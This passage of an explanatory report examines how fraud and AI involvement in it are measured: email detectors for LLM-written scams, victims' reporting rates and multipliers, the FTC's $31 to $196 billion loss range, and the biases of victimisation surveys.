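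It would be better to thoroughly investigate a random sample of a few hundred complaints, using saved recordings, messages and, where possible, evidence seized from offenders. Comparing the findings with the labels would show how often the labels wrongly indicate AI involvement and how often they miss it. The investigations would be expensive, and many victims keep no recording of a call.

### Detecting AI in emails

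With written messages, researchers can examine the text instead of relying on the victim's judgement. The most careful attempt is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, by Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025). They worked with Barracuda Networks, an email security company, to study hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails that its systems detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

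Nobody knows who or what wrote a given scam email, so the team needed emails whose origin was clear to test their detectors. They used scam emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which were almost certainly written by people. The share of these that a detector flags as AI-written is its false-positive rate, or one minus its specificity. To see what the detectors would miss, the team also had language models write a varied set of emails. They calibrated three detection methods on the two sets and then ran them on scam emails sent after the release.

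All three methods showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimate that language models wrote at least about 51 per cent of the spam and 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages in the collection by April 2025.

"At least" makes sense for a detector that rarely gives false alarms but misses some AI text. In an invented example, a detector flags 1 per cent of emails from before ChatGPT, catches 80 per cent of AI-written ones and flags 41 per cent of a new batch. The formula gives (0.41 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 51 per cent, so the raw 41 per cent would be an underestimate. The FBI figures need the same correction, but here the researchers could measure the error rates.

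The date trick measures false alarms on emails from 2022, and human writing may have changed since then. People who read chatbot prose all day may pick up its habits, and scammers copy one another's templates. If so, the detector would wrongly flag more human emails in 2025 than it did in the test. Extra false alarms seem unlikely to explain a rise to half of all spam. They matter more for the 14 per cent estimate, because a few percentage points of them would account for a good part of it.

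The sample also comes from one company's customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, and contains only emails that Barracuda caught. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Hao says that attackers mainly use AI to get past spam filters and remove errors. If AI does help emails get past filters, a sample of caught emails will understate its use. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* extends the result to "the average junk/spam folder", but a single vendor's data can't support that claim. Spam also includes plenty of unwanted advertising, so AI's share of spam can't be taken as its share of fraud.

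The suspected AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but they were no more urgent in tone. Hao and colleagues also found clusters of messages that looked like rewordings of one another. Barracuda compares this to the way marketers test several versions of an advertisement, although variation also helps emails get past filters that look for repeated text. So "AI-generated" covers emails that a person drafted and a chatbot tidied up, and these count as AI involvement even if the original draft would have brought in the same money.

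Comparing the 14 per cent with the FBI's figures gives a rough idea of how often complainants miss AI involvement. If AI was involved in 14 per cent of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints to IC3, the 135 labelled as involving AI would be about 4 per cent of the true cases, assuming no false labels. The two groups are not really comparable, because most of the emails Barracuda caught presumably caused no losses, while IC3 hears mainly from companies that lost money. The 4 per cent also can't apply to investment fraud, where it would imply that AI was involved in about 150 per cent of complaints, so each type of fraud needs its own error rates.

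### Newer counts and why they disagree

Hao and colleagues' data stop in April 2025, but Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* has figures up to January 2026. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords, money or information. Hoxhunt is a security company that analyses the attacks its 4 million users report. It found that AI-generated emails made up 1 to 4 per cent of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56 per cent in December and 40 per cent in January.

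| Source | Emails examined | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | at least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | at least 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Threats that users reported | January to November 2025 | under 5% a month |
| Hoxhunt | Threats that users reported | December 2025 | 56% |
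| Hoxhunt | Threats that users reported | January 2026 | 40% |

For April 2025 these sources differ at least threefold, or tenfold if the comparison is with spam, partly because they looked at different emails. Barracuda's emails had triggered its detection systems, while Hoxhunt's had reached someone who found them suspicious. Hoxhunt's count misses polished AI emails that nobody suspects, and Barracuda's probably does too.

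The tests also differed. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), the signs of AI that Hoxhunt found included descriptive comments in the emails' HTML, the code that controls their layout. Chatbots tend to add such comments when they write code. Someone who pastes AI-written sentences into an old template leaves no comments, so this sign would miss much of what Hao and colleagues set out to detect. One popular phishing kit with AI-written code could also put the comments into a great many emails at once. That would explain a jump from 4 to 56 per cent within a month better than thousands of offenders suddenly changing their habits, but the published figures are not enough to show which happened.

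Some higher figures have less evidence to support them. Petri's *AI Has Become the Default Tool for Phishing Campaigns* reports, citing "industry data" relayed by the software company Kaseya, that about 83 per cent of phishing emails use AI "in some form" and that around 40 per cent of business email compromise involves generative AI. Without knowing which emails were examined or what counted as a sign of AI, readers cannot correct these figures or compare them with others.

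Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a broader collection of emails in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. It contains 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, submitted by members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. They criticise earlier work for relying on data from a few organisations. They sort the emails by theme, by what the recipient is supposed to do and by whom the sender impersonates. They also draw on an archive going back to 2015, which could supply the human-written baseline for repeating Hao and colleagues' test on a much wider sample.

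A detector that reads only the body of an email would miss a lot. About 13 per cent of the emails in the collection had attachments, and when the attachment was a PDF, the story was often there, with little in the email itself. Among emails with a fake invoice, the share with instructions to get in touch another way, typically by phone, rose from 7 per cent in 2015 to 47 per cent in 2025. In those cases, the persuasion happens in a conversation that email filters don't record.

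Investment and romance fraud also take place in conversations, but the evidence of AI use there is thinner. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, gathered 175,430 scam exchanges from screenshots posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to draw the recipient into a chat roughly doubled each year, while those that push a link grew by 57 per cent a year. Chatbots would make the first kind cheaper to run, so the pattern fits growing use of AI. It would also fit the expansion of scam compounds staffed by people, or a growing habit of posting screenshots, and a screenshot does not show whether a person or a model wrote the scammer's messages. The collection begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so a calibration like Hao and colleagues' is possible in principle, but many of the messages are short and follow rigid scripts,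 which makes AI-written text hard to detect.

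## The share of victims who report

Correcting the AI label improves the data only for complaints that an agency has already received. To estimate the total number of crimes, an analyst also needs the *reporting rate*, the number of reports divided by the number of incidents. If callers posing as grandchildren defraud 1,000 people and 50 of the victims tell the FBI, the reporting rate is 5 per cent. The *multiplier* is one divided by the reporting rate, which is 20 in this example. Multiplying the 50 reports by 20 gives the 1,000 incidents.

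This works only if the reporting rate covers the same crime, place, period and receiving body as the reports. Published rates for fraud and cybercrime range from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent, so using one that doesn't match can greatly change the estimate.

### Whom victims tell, and about what

In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims could name more than one recipient of their complaint.

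| Recipient of the complaint | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | about 45% |
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Card company, bank or other payment service | about 12% |
| Better Business Bureau | just over 2% |
| Local police or consumer agency | 1.5% |
| State or federal authority | under 1% |
| Any government body or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |

If Ruth Ames had told only the payment company, she would count towards the 45 per cent but not the 4.8 per cent. Either figure could appear in a headline as the share of victims who complain.

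The reporting rate also depends on the type of fraud. About 20 per cent of people cheated by a debt-relief scheme complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but less than 1 per cent of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. The correct multiplier is therefore about 5 for debt relief and more than 100 for weight loss. Using the overall multiplier of 21 for both would overstate the number of debt-relief victims roughly fourfold and understate the number of weight-loss victims almost fivefold or more.

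Other countries show a similar spread. Sikra et al., in *Investigating what promotes and deters Scottish cybercrime reporting*, cite a Scottish government survey in which 6.6 per cent of people whose bank details were stolen told the police, compared with 1.8 per cent of those affected by a scam phone call. Correia divides the number of officially recorded crimes in England and Wales by the number estimated from a national survey. Between 2016 and 2019, the result was 50 to 59 per cent for theft, 6 to 8 per cent for fraud and 0.7 to 2.4 per cent for computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses.

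The effect of age on reporting is less clear. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), people aged 60 and over file more fraud reports per head than younger adults. But this does not measure the share of victims who report, and about 74 per cent of the older group's reports mention no loss. Older people may receive more scam calls, or be more willing to report one that failed. Some also have others report for them, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over. Anderson found no statistically significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining.

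### Asking victims

Anderson's 4.8 per cent comes from a survey of people's own accounts of what they did, which can't count victims who never noticed the fraud. Those victims would not have reported it, so leaving them out makes the reporting rate look too high.

The surveys also mostly picked up small losses. In 2017 the median loss was $100, and three quarters of victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less. The 4.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to whether someone who loses a retirement fund to a fake trading platform would report it.

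Surveys with other definitions give higher rates. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of online fraud victims who went to the police as 11.5 per cent in the United Kingdom, 13.4 per cent in Portugal, 14 per cent in the United States and about 12 to 14 per cent in the Netherlands. The American figure comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, which counted only victims who lost money. It is about nine times the 1.5 per cent who told Anderson's interviewers that they had complained to a local authority. Anderson's three surveys also covered American fraud, and one took place in the same year as the Bureau's, so much of the difference presumably comes from what each survey counted as fraud.

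Asking people what they would do is much less reliable. The Hague University of Applied Sciences summarises a 2025 Dutch study, by Matthijsse and two colleagues, of ransomware attacks on freelancers and small and medium-sized firms. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. About 92 per cent of the 2,496 entrepreneurs who had never had such an attack said they would contact the police after one, but only about 18 per cent of the 189 who had been attacked did so.

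### Looking up known victims

When a government agency sues a fraudulent company, it may obtain the company's customer database, which lists people who lost money whether or not they complained. Researchers can use it to count incidents without relying on victims' memories. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an FTC economist, compared customer lists from nine such cases with complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database.

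| Case | Approximate average loss | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | $40–90 | 12.3 million | 4,271 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday-loan applications) | $30–40 | 2.0 million | 1,403 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | $90 | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | $60 | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday-loan applications) | $110 | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 |
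| PHLG (money transfers for imposter scams) | $500 | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | $2,200 | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | $1,600–8,000 | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | $2,800 | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 |

People who lose thousands of dollars complain more often than people who lose tens of dollars. The FTC gives an average reporting rate of 2.0 per cent for cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7 per cent for the others. No case had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

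These two averages are sensitive to how the cases are weighted and which ones are included. They match the result of giving every case equal weight, although Case B has more than 4,600 times as many victims as PHLG. Pooling the victims instead gives a rate of 0.05 per cent for the six low-loss cases and 3.9 per cent for the three high-loss cases. Without PHLG, the 2.0 per cent average falls to 0.26 per cent. PHLG is also unusual because about 90 per cent of its complaints went to the money-transfer companies Western Union and MoneyGram.

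The choice of cases probably pushes the rates up. Raval needed at least 150 complaints per case for the statistics to work, so a small fraud could enter the study only if a large share of its victims complained. MoneyNow, with 1,801 victims, needed at least 83 complaints per 1,000 victims to qualify. Some of the complaints were also about unwanted calls and may have come from people who lost nothing.

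Raval found that the number of complaints per victim fell by 61 per cent as the share of Black residents in a postal area went from zero to 100 per cent, and by 43 per cent for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. The pattern held for large losses as well as small ones. Raval doubts that lack of information explains the pattern, because people who have lost thousands of dollars know that something went wrong and have good reason to find out where to complain. Who complains also depends on the body receiving the complaints. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found that complaints to the CFPB come from a quite different mix of communities. A scam that moves from one neighbourhood to another can therefore produce more or fewer complaints even if the number of victims stays the same.

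### Checking the criminals' own records

Police who get inside a criminal operation can see victims whom no company database or survey would list. In July 2022, FBI agents gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware group. They used it for seven months to identify victims and offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them around the world (The Record, *We hacked the hackers*). Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, estimated that only 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement during those months, or about 260 if he was referring to the 1,300 (Axios, *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*, 2023).

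Axios writes that most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations. They almost certainly noticed the attack, and many had a lot to lose, but four in five did not report it to any law enforcement agency.

Individuals and small businesses seem to report less. They were the main targets of Deadbolt, a ransomware group that locked storage devices. Meurs and colleagues cite their earlier study, which put the reporting rate for Deadbolt at 2.8 to 5.1 per cent. NL Times' *Dutch police recover over 150 ransomware decryption keys* (2022) reports that Dutch police counted 20,000 affected devices worldwide, at least 1,000 of them in the Netherlands. With 1,000 victims, those rates would mean 28 to 51 reports. Victims would have benefited from reporting, because the police tricked the group into handing over keys and helped all the Dutch victims who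 had come forward.

*The role of law enforcement in remediating ransomware attacks*, by Adam, reports a much higher rate than the Hive figure: 97 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware reported it, according to a survey for the security company Sophos. The survey covered organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 14 countries in early 2024, and counted reports to any official body, not just law enforcement. Some countries also require organisations to report attacks. These differences could account for much of the gap with Hive. The survey also relied on IT managers' answers about their own employers, which nobody checked against official records. The Dutch national statistics office's survey found that about 48 per cent of ransomware attacks on large companies were reported to the police.

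A scam operation's ledger, with a line for each payment, would be the fraud equivalent of the Hive control panel. Investigators could look up the people listed in complaint databases and calculate a reporting rate for large losses, which neither Anderson's surveys nor Raval's cases can provide.

### From $31 billion to $196 billion

The main weakness of the FTC's estimate of what fraud cost Americans in 2024 is the lack of a reporting rate for large losses. The agency grouped reported losses by size and divided each group's total by an assumed reporting rate. Its high estimate uses Raval's two averages, which give $7.7 billion ($154 million ÷ 0.02) for losses under $1,000 and about $188 billion ($12.6 billion ÷ 0.067) for everything larger, or about $196 billion in total.

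For the low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The table splits the larger losses at $10,000 to show the effect of this assumption.

| Size of loss | Reported | High: assumed rate | High: estimated loss | Low: assumed rate | Low: estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154m | 2.0% | $7.7bn | 2.0% | $7.7bn |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791m | 6.7% | $11.8bn | 6.7% | $11.8bn |
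| $10,000 or more | $11.8bn | 6.7% | $176.1bn | 100% | $11.8bn |
| Total | $12.7bn | | $195.6bn | | $31.3bn |

(The FTC's own high total is $195.9 billion. The difference is rounding.)

The first two rows are the same in both estimates, so the whole sixfold gap comes from the assumed reporting rate in the third. Only 13 per cent of people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they account for 93 per cent of the reported losses. If 20 per cent of victims with losses that large report them, the estimated total is about $79 billion, compared with about $43 billion if 50 per cent do.

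Neither end of the range is a good guess. A rate of 100 per cent is certainly wrong, and the Hive victims suggest it may be far off even when the harm is serious. The 6.7 per cent comes from three business-opportunity and coaching schemes with much smaller average losses, and people who lose their savings probably complain more often than that. Even within the top group, someone who lost $500,000 may be more likely to report than someone who lost $12,000. The calculation scales up dollars, not people, so this would make the high estimate too high.

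The FTC calls the low figure "very conservative", but it is not a strict minimum, because the 2.0 per cent reporting rate for small losses could be too high. With the 0.26 per cent that remains after removing PHLG, losses under $1,000 would come to about $60 billion instead of $7.7 billion. That seems too high, since at $250 per victim it would mean 240 million incidents in a year, nearly one for every American adult. The 2.0 per cent may therefore be more accurate than its derivation suggests.

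The FTC's report gives both ends of the range and explains the uncertainty, but the high figure also appears without the low one. In testimony to Congress in 2026, the FTC said the cost "could be as high as $195.9 billion", and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* repeated that number. Readers who see only the upper figure can't tell that it depends heavily on three court cases.

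### When the reporting rate moves

An unknown reporting rate is less of a problem for measuring growth, provided that the rate stays the same. By definition,

reports = reporting rate × incidents

so if the rate is constant, reports and incidents grow by the same percentage, whether the rate is 2 per cent or 20. If the rate changes, the growth in reports combines two things. Suppose 100,000 frauds happen in one year and victims report 5 per cent of them, which makes 5,000 reports. The next year there are 105,000 frauds and victims report 6 per cent, which makes 6,300. Reports have risen by 26 per cent but fraud by only 5 per cent (1.26 ÷ 1.20 = 1.05).

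An analyst who kept using the old multiplier of 20 would estimate 126,000 frauds in the second year, 21,000 more than actually happened. If voice cloning became cheap that same year, the excess could easily end up in an estimate of uplift. Even the real increase of 5,000 would only measure how much fraud grew, not how much of it AI added.

Something very similar happened in England and Wales, where recorded fraud rose by 42 per cent between 2016 and 2019 while the survey estimate of incidents rose by 5 per cent, according to figures Correia compiled. The gap was wider for computer misuse, where recorded crimes rose by 79 per cent between 2016 and 2018 while estimated incidents fell by about half. The statistics office published the 2016 estimates as experimental, and every survey estimate has a margin of error, so the 5 per cent figure especially is imprecise. The reporting rate can also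 fall. In the year to March 2021, reports of computer misuse rose by 16 per cent, but the survey estimate of incidents, by then based on telephone interviews, was 85 per cent above its pre-pandemic level.

The clearest evidence that reporting rates change comes from the FTC's redesign of its online complaint site, which it launched on 22 October 2020 without advance notice. The new version cut the process from seven steps to two, let people tell their story at the start, and stressed that a report would help protect others. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after. They fitted a trend to each period and measured the jump between the two on the day of the change, a method called *regression discontinuity*. This works only if fraud itself did not change abruptly at the same time.

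Online complaints rose by 28 per cent, but the number of visitors to the site did not rise, and neither did complaints by phone or to the CFPB and the Better Business Bureau. The extra reports came from people who would previously have given up halfway through the form.

The redesign also changed what the complaints contained. Complaints about telemarketing and imposter scams increased the most, so those frauds would have appeared to be spreading faster than others. People also wrote 36 per cent less. If a similar change to the FBI's form led complainants to leave out details, fewer would mention AI and the labelled share would fall.

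Complaints that gave an age of 60 or over rose by about 40 per cent, partly because more people filled in the age field. According to the FTC's report on older consumers, their loss reports rose by 59 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Some of that increase may be due to the new reporting form, which was in use for only the last ten weeks of 2020, but the form can't explain the 351 per cent rise in their reports of losses above $100,000 over the same period.

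### Do victims report AI cases more often?

Even if every report were correctly labelled as involving AI or not, the share of AI cases among reports would equal their share among incidents only if victims reported both kinds of case at the same rate. Suppose AI is involved in 10 per cent of frauds, and victims report 5 per cent of frauds without AI. AI cases will make up about 15 per cent of reports if victims report 8 per cent of them, but about 6 per cent if victims report only 3 per cent of them.

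The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies reported losses by 7.1 to account for unreported ones, which corresponds to a reporting rate of about 14 per cent. The group appears to have applied the same multiplier to AI-labelled losses to get its $6.3 billion figure. This assumes that AI makes no difference to reporting, which no study has tested.

Victims may report AI fraud at a higher rate than other fraud. A cloned voice is new and alarming, and news stories about such calls may prompt victims to come forward. The little evidence on publicity suggests a modest effect. When the FTC launched a campaign in March 2021 to get more reports from low-income communities, online complaints rose by only about 4 per cent, an increase that Grosz and Raval could not distinguish from chance. But a campaign about reporting differs from a news story about cloned voices, and they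 measured only the short-term response. Larger losses could matter more than publicity. If AI helps offenders take bigger sums, victims will report more of those crimes for that reason alone.

AI could also lower the share of victims who report. If chatbots make it worthwhile to cheat many people out of $50 each, much of the added fraud will involve small losses, which victims seldom report. More convincing deceptions may also leave more people, such as donors to a fake charity, unaware that they were deceived, so they never report it. Cases like Ruth's, in which the victim reports the fraud but the AI goes unnoticed, instead lower the sensitivity of the label.

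The direction probably differs from one crime to another. Someone who loses $100,000 after seeing a fake celebrity video has a large loss to report and can easily see that AI was involved, while the target of a small AI-written text scam has lost little and sees no obvious sign of AI. Raval's method could settle the question for particular schemes. Investigators would need victim lists from two similar operations, only one of which used AI, and could then count how many people on each list had complained.

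## Surveys that ask people whether they were defrauded

Investigators have victim lists only for schemes they have already broken into. Statistical agencies reach other victims, including those who told nobody, through *victimisation surveys*, in which interviewers ask a random sample of the population what crimes they have suffered. Official surveys in the United States and in England and Wales both cover fraud. The measured rate is about seven times as high in England and Wales as in the United States, mostly because the surveys define fraud differently.

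### From one interview to a national estimate

The 2017 Supplemental Fraud Survey added questions about fraud to the end of the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts in a representative sample of US households. About 51,200 adults answered them, in person or by telephone, according to *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021).

Suppose Ruth Ames's household had been sampled and the call from her supposed grandson had come that year. The interviewer would first have read her a series of *screening questions* on seven types of fraud, such as fake charities, fake debts and false investments. The questions cover the 12 months before the interview, known as the *reference period*. Ruth would have said yes when asked whether she had given money to someone who pretended to be a relative. The interviewer would then have asked how much she lost, whom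 she told and how it affected her. If the same trick had worked on her twice, these follow-up questions would have covered only the more recent incident. The survey would have used her answers to decide whether the incident counted as fraud and, if so, which type.

Analysts then weight the answers so that the sample represents the country. Each respondent represented roughly 4,800 adults on average, out of about 244 million. The survey's estimate of 3.04 million victims, or 1.25 per cent of adults, therefore comes from around 640 people who reported fraud. The margin of error puts the share between 1.13 and 1.36 per cent. Estimates for single types of fraud are based on far fewer people. The estimate of 36,010 investment fraud victims, for example, comes from ten respondents or fewer, and one more would have raised it by about 13 per cent.

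The Bureau of Justice Statistics' page for its *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* still lists 2017 as the latest year with data, so the United States has no official survey estimate of how many people have been defrauded since ChatGPT's release.

### Two definitions of fraud

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit people aged 16 and over in private households throughout the year, and they too ask about the previous 12 months. The Office for National Statistics estimates in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the survey year ending June 2026. This is about 9 incidents per 100 people in that age group, which numbers around 49 million. The share of people who were victims is somewhat lower because some suffered more than one fraud.

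Of the 4.5 million incidents, 2.8 million were bank and credit account fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details. American statisticians call this identity theft and measure it in a separate survey. That survey put the share of victims at 10.2 per cent in 2016, according to *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023). The English definition of fraud also includes incidents in which the victim only risked a loss, whereas the American fraud survey counted only victims who paid money and did not get all of it back.

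The earlier bulletin *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), also from the Office for National Statistics, has enough detail to convert its figures roughly to the American definition. It covers the year ending March 2025.

| Incidents included | Number | Per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud | 4.2m | 8.6 |
| Without bank and credit account fraud | 1.7m | 3.5 |
| Only those with a loss | 1.2m | 2.5 |
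| Only those without a full refund | 0.7m | 1.4 |

The result is close to the American 1.25 per cent, though the match is partly luck. The third row assumes that losses were as common in these frauds as in fraud overall. The last row leaves out everyone who got a full refund, whereas the American survey counts people who recovered their money only by filing a claim or taking legal action. The two surveys are more than seven years apart. Even so, differences in definition can clearly account for most of the sevenfold gap.

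The definition of fraud also affects estimates within a single survey. Morgan gives five prevalence figures from the same American interviews. The highest, 1.60 per cent, includes everyone who said yes to a screening question. The lowest, 0.78 per cent, includes some types of fraud only if the victim tried to recover the money and saw no chance of success.

### Surveys that find ten times as much

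The Bureau of Justice Statistics had expected about 12 per cent of respondents to be fraud victims. The survey found far fewer, so the Bureau commissioned Langton and colleagues to find out why, and they compared the survey with 14 other sources. Some of the other surveys, mostly by companies, charities and consumer bodies, appear below.

| Survey | Year | Sample | Subject | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
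| Supplemental Fraud Survey | 2017 | 51,200 | Seven types of fraud | 1.25% |
| AARP, Fraud Watch Network | 2013 | 11,741 | Internet fraud | 2.1% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 2011 | 3,638 | Consumer fraud | 10.8% |
| National White Collar Crime Center | 2010 | 2,503 | White-collar crime | 16.5% |
| AARP, investment fraud | 2017 | 1,028 | Investors only | 18.3% |
| Ipsos for Microsoft | 2016 | 1,000 | Tech support scams | 21.0% |

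The two highest figures come from surveys about a single type of fraud, even though a survey about one type should find fewer victims than a survey about seven. The AARP investment study interviewed only investors, which explains part of its result. The interview method doesn't seem to explain much. Telephone and web surveys both appear at the high and low ends of the range, and in the American supplement the figures for telephone and face-to-face interviews did not differ significantly.

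The fraud rate a survey reports can depend heavily on whether it counts attempts as well as losses. In AARP's Fraud Watch survey, 2.1 per cent of respondents had lost money. Adding people who responded to a fraudulent offer without losing anything raises the figure to 6.8 per cent, and adding everyone who received an offer raises it to 67 per cent.

Surveys can also count bad purchases and other disappointments as fraud. Before the American survey began, its designers tested draft questions on about 340 people and asked them to explain each yes. Some who said yes had lost money on a legitimate investment or lent money to relatives who spent it on something else. Others had bought fast food that did not look like the picture. The designers rewrote the questions until such answers became uncommon. The Federal Trade Commission's 2011 survey, by contrast, counted people who had paid for a business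 opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect, which can happen without fraud.

The American survey may also have missed real victims. The commission's interviewers asked about specific scams one at a time, such as paying someone to remove accurate information from a credit record. The supplement starts with broad categories, and respondents get questions about credit repair only if they first say yes to a general question about products and services. A broad question may not remind them of a specific scam. The supplement also comes at the end of an interview about crimes such as burglary and assault, so respondents may not think a worthless credit-repair service counts. Langton and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributed, and recommend randomly assigning people to different versions of the questions.

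### How a small error rate swamps a rare crime

Suppose 500 of a survey's 50,000 respondents, or 1 per cent, lost money to fraud. If all 500 say so, but 1 per cent of the other 49,500 also say yes by mistake, the survey counts 495 false victims and puts prevalence at 1.99 per cent, almost double the true rate. If one in five real victims kept quiet, the count would drop by only 100, a much smaller error.

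If 1 per cent of people have been defrauded, no more than about one non-victim in 900 can wrongly report fraud without false victims exceeding a tenth of all reported victims. False reports also make increases in fraud look proportionally smaller. If true prevalence doubled from 1 to 2 per cent while 1 per cent of non-victims wrongly reported fraud, the survey figure would rise by only about half, from 1.99 to 2.98 per cent.

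A recent test shows how high the error rate can get. In *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026) used a web survey to put the American screening questions to 11,014 members of a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample. The survey was meant to find people for in-depth interviews, not to measure prevalence. The table compares the share who said yes with the share who did so in the official survey, before its follow-up questions removed anyone.

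| Screening question | Official survey, 2017 | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Products or services | 1.08% | 21.4% |
| Prize or grant | 0.17% | 22.5% |
| Fake charity | 0.14% | 12.9% |
| Fake debt | 0.12% | 10.9% |
| Job or business opportunity | 0.09% | 10.1% |
| Someone posing as family or friend | 0.06% | 10.0% |
| False investment | 0.03% | 11.0% |
| Any of these | 1.60% | 36.1% |

Investment fraud has grown since 2017, but not by a factor of more than 300. Each question drew a yes from at least 10 per cent of the panel, however rare that fraud was in the official survey. This would happen if about a tenth of the panel said yes to almost anything. Panel members who reported any fraud said yes to an average of 2.7 of the seven questions, compared with 1.05 in the official survey. Interviewers spoke to some of the people who had reported crimes in this and two similar web surveys, and found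 that many had meant spam, telemarketing and other annoyances. Polls that use such panels can't measure a rare crime without checking what each respondent means.

### Misdated and forgotten frauds

People often remember an event as more recent than it was. Survey researchers call this *telescoping*, and it leads surveys to count crimes that happened before the reference period. Suppose 100 respondents lost money during the reference period and another 100 in the year before. If 20 of the earlier victims place their loss inside the period and 5 of the later victims place theirs before it, the survey counts 115. If another 15 of the later victims have forgotten their loss, the survey counts 100, which matches the true total even though 20 of the people counted lost money before the period began.

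One remedy is a *bounded interview*. In the main US crime survey, interviewers return to the same households every six months, up to seven times, so they can discard incidents that people already described on the previous visit. Until 2006, the agency used the first interview only for this comparison. Since then it has also included first interviews in its estimates, with a statistical adjustment. Morgan notes that the fraud supplement had no such adjustment, so its estimate of 1.25 per cent may include older frauds.

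A one-off survey has no earlier interview to compare answers with. *Victims of cybercrime in Europe* (Reep-van den Bergh and Junger, 2018), a review of nine European surveys, recommends asking about a longer period, such as the past five years, before asking about the past year. People can then report an older incident without misdating it into the past year. The review cites Dutch research in which leaving out the first question led to a lot of this misdating, known as telescoping. The American fraud supplement lacked this protection as well, because its interviewers asked directly about the past 12 months.

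Forgetting is harder to fix. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its main survey in 1992, it added cues to help people recall incidents, according to *The Future of the NCVS*. Detailed lists of scams, like the Federal Trade Commission's, probably help in the same way, but they may prompt more false positives. A shorter reference period would also reduce forgetting, but six months yield only about half as many victims as twelve, so the agency would need twice the sample. Cues can't help people who never noticed the fraud, for instance because they don't check their bank accounts, as Kemp, Miró-Llinares and Moneva note in *The Dark Figure and the Cyber Fraud Rise in Europe* (2020).

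### Who answers, and what they admit

Many people in a random sample never take part. In the American survey, 77 per cent of eligible adults answered the fraud questions, but counting households that refused the main survey lowers the overall response rate to 57.6 per cent. The agency's own analysis found no evidence that nonresponse biased the fraud estimates.

Non-response biases a survey if victims are more or less willing than other people to take part. If 3 per cent of people are victims, and 70 per cent of victims but 55 per cent of others respond, the survey will show a prevalence of 3.8 per cent. Reep-van den Bergh and Junger describe Dutch evidence of this bias. Victims of online shopping fraud who had gone to the police took part more often than non-victims, though victims of other computer crime did not. Victims of cybercrime also responded sooner or needed fewer reminders, so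 persistent reminders should bring the sample closer to the population. The bias could also run the other way, because victims like Ruth may not want to discuss money with another stranger on the telephone.

Household surveys leave out people in care homes and prisons, as well as companies. For companies in England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics cites the Home Office's Economic Crime Survey of 2024, in which 27 per cent of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. Fake invoices were the most common type, affecting 11 per cent.

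Some victims answer the survey but do not consider what happened to them fraud. The American interviewers avoided the word in their screening questions and asked only later whether the person felt like a fraud victim. About 77 per cent of those whose answers met the survey's definition of fraud said yes, but only 56 per cent of those who had paid a fake tax debt did. A survey that opened with "Were you a victim of fraud?" would therefore miss many victims.

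Some victims may tell a survey that nothing happened. Researchers can measure how often this occurs with a *reverse record check*, in which they draw a sample from a list of known victims and have interviewers ask them the usual questions without knowing who is on the list. If 240 out of 400 known victims mention the fraud, the survey's sensitivity is 60 per cent. A measured prevalence of 1.2 per cent would then mean a true prevalence of 2 per cent, provided there were no false positives. People in police files have already reported what happened, so they may be more willing to tell an interviewer, which would make the survey look more sensitive than it is. The customer databases that Raval used would give a fairer test because they also contain people who never complained.

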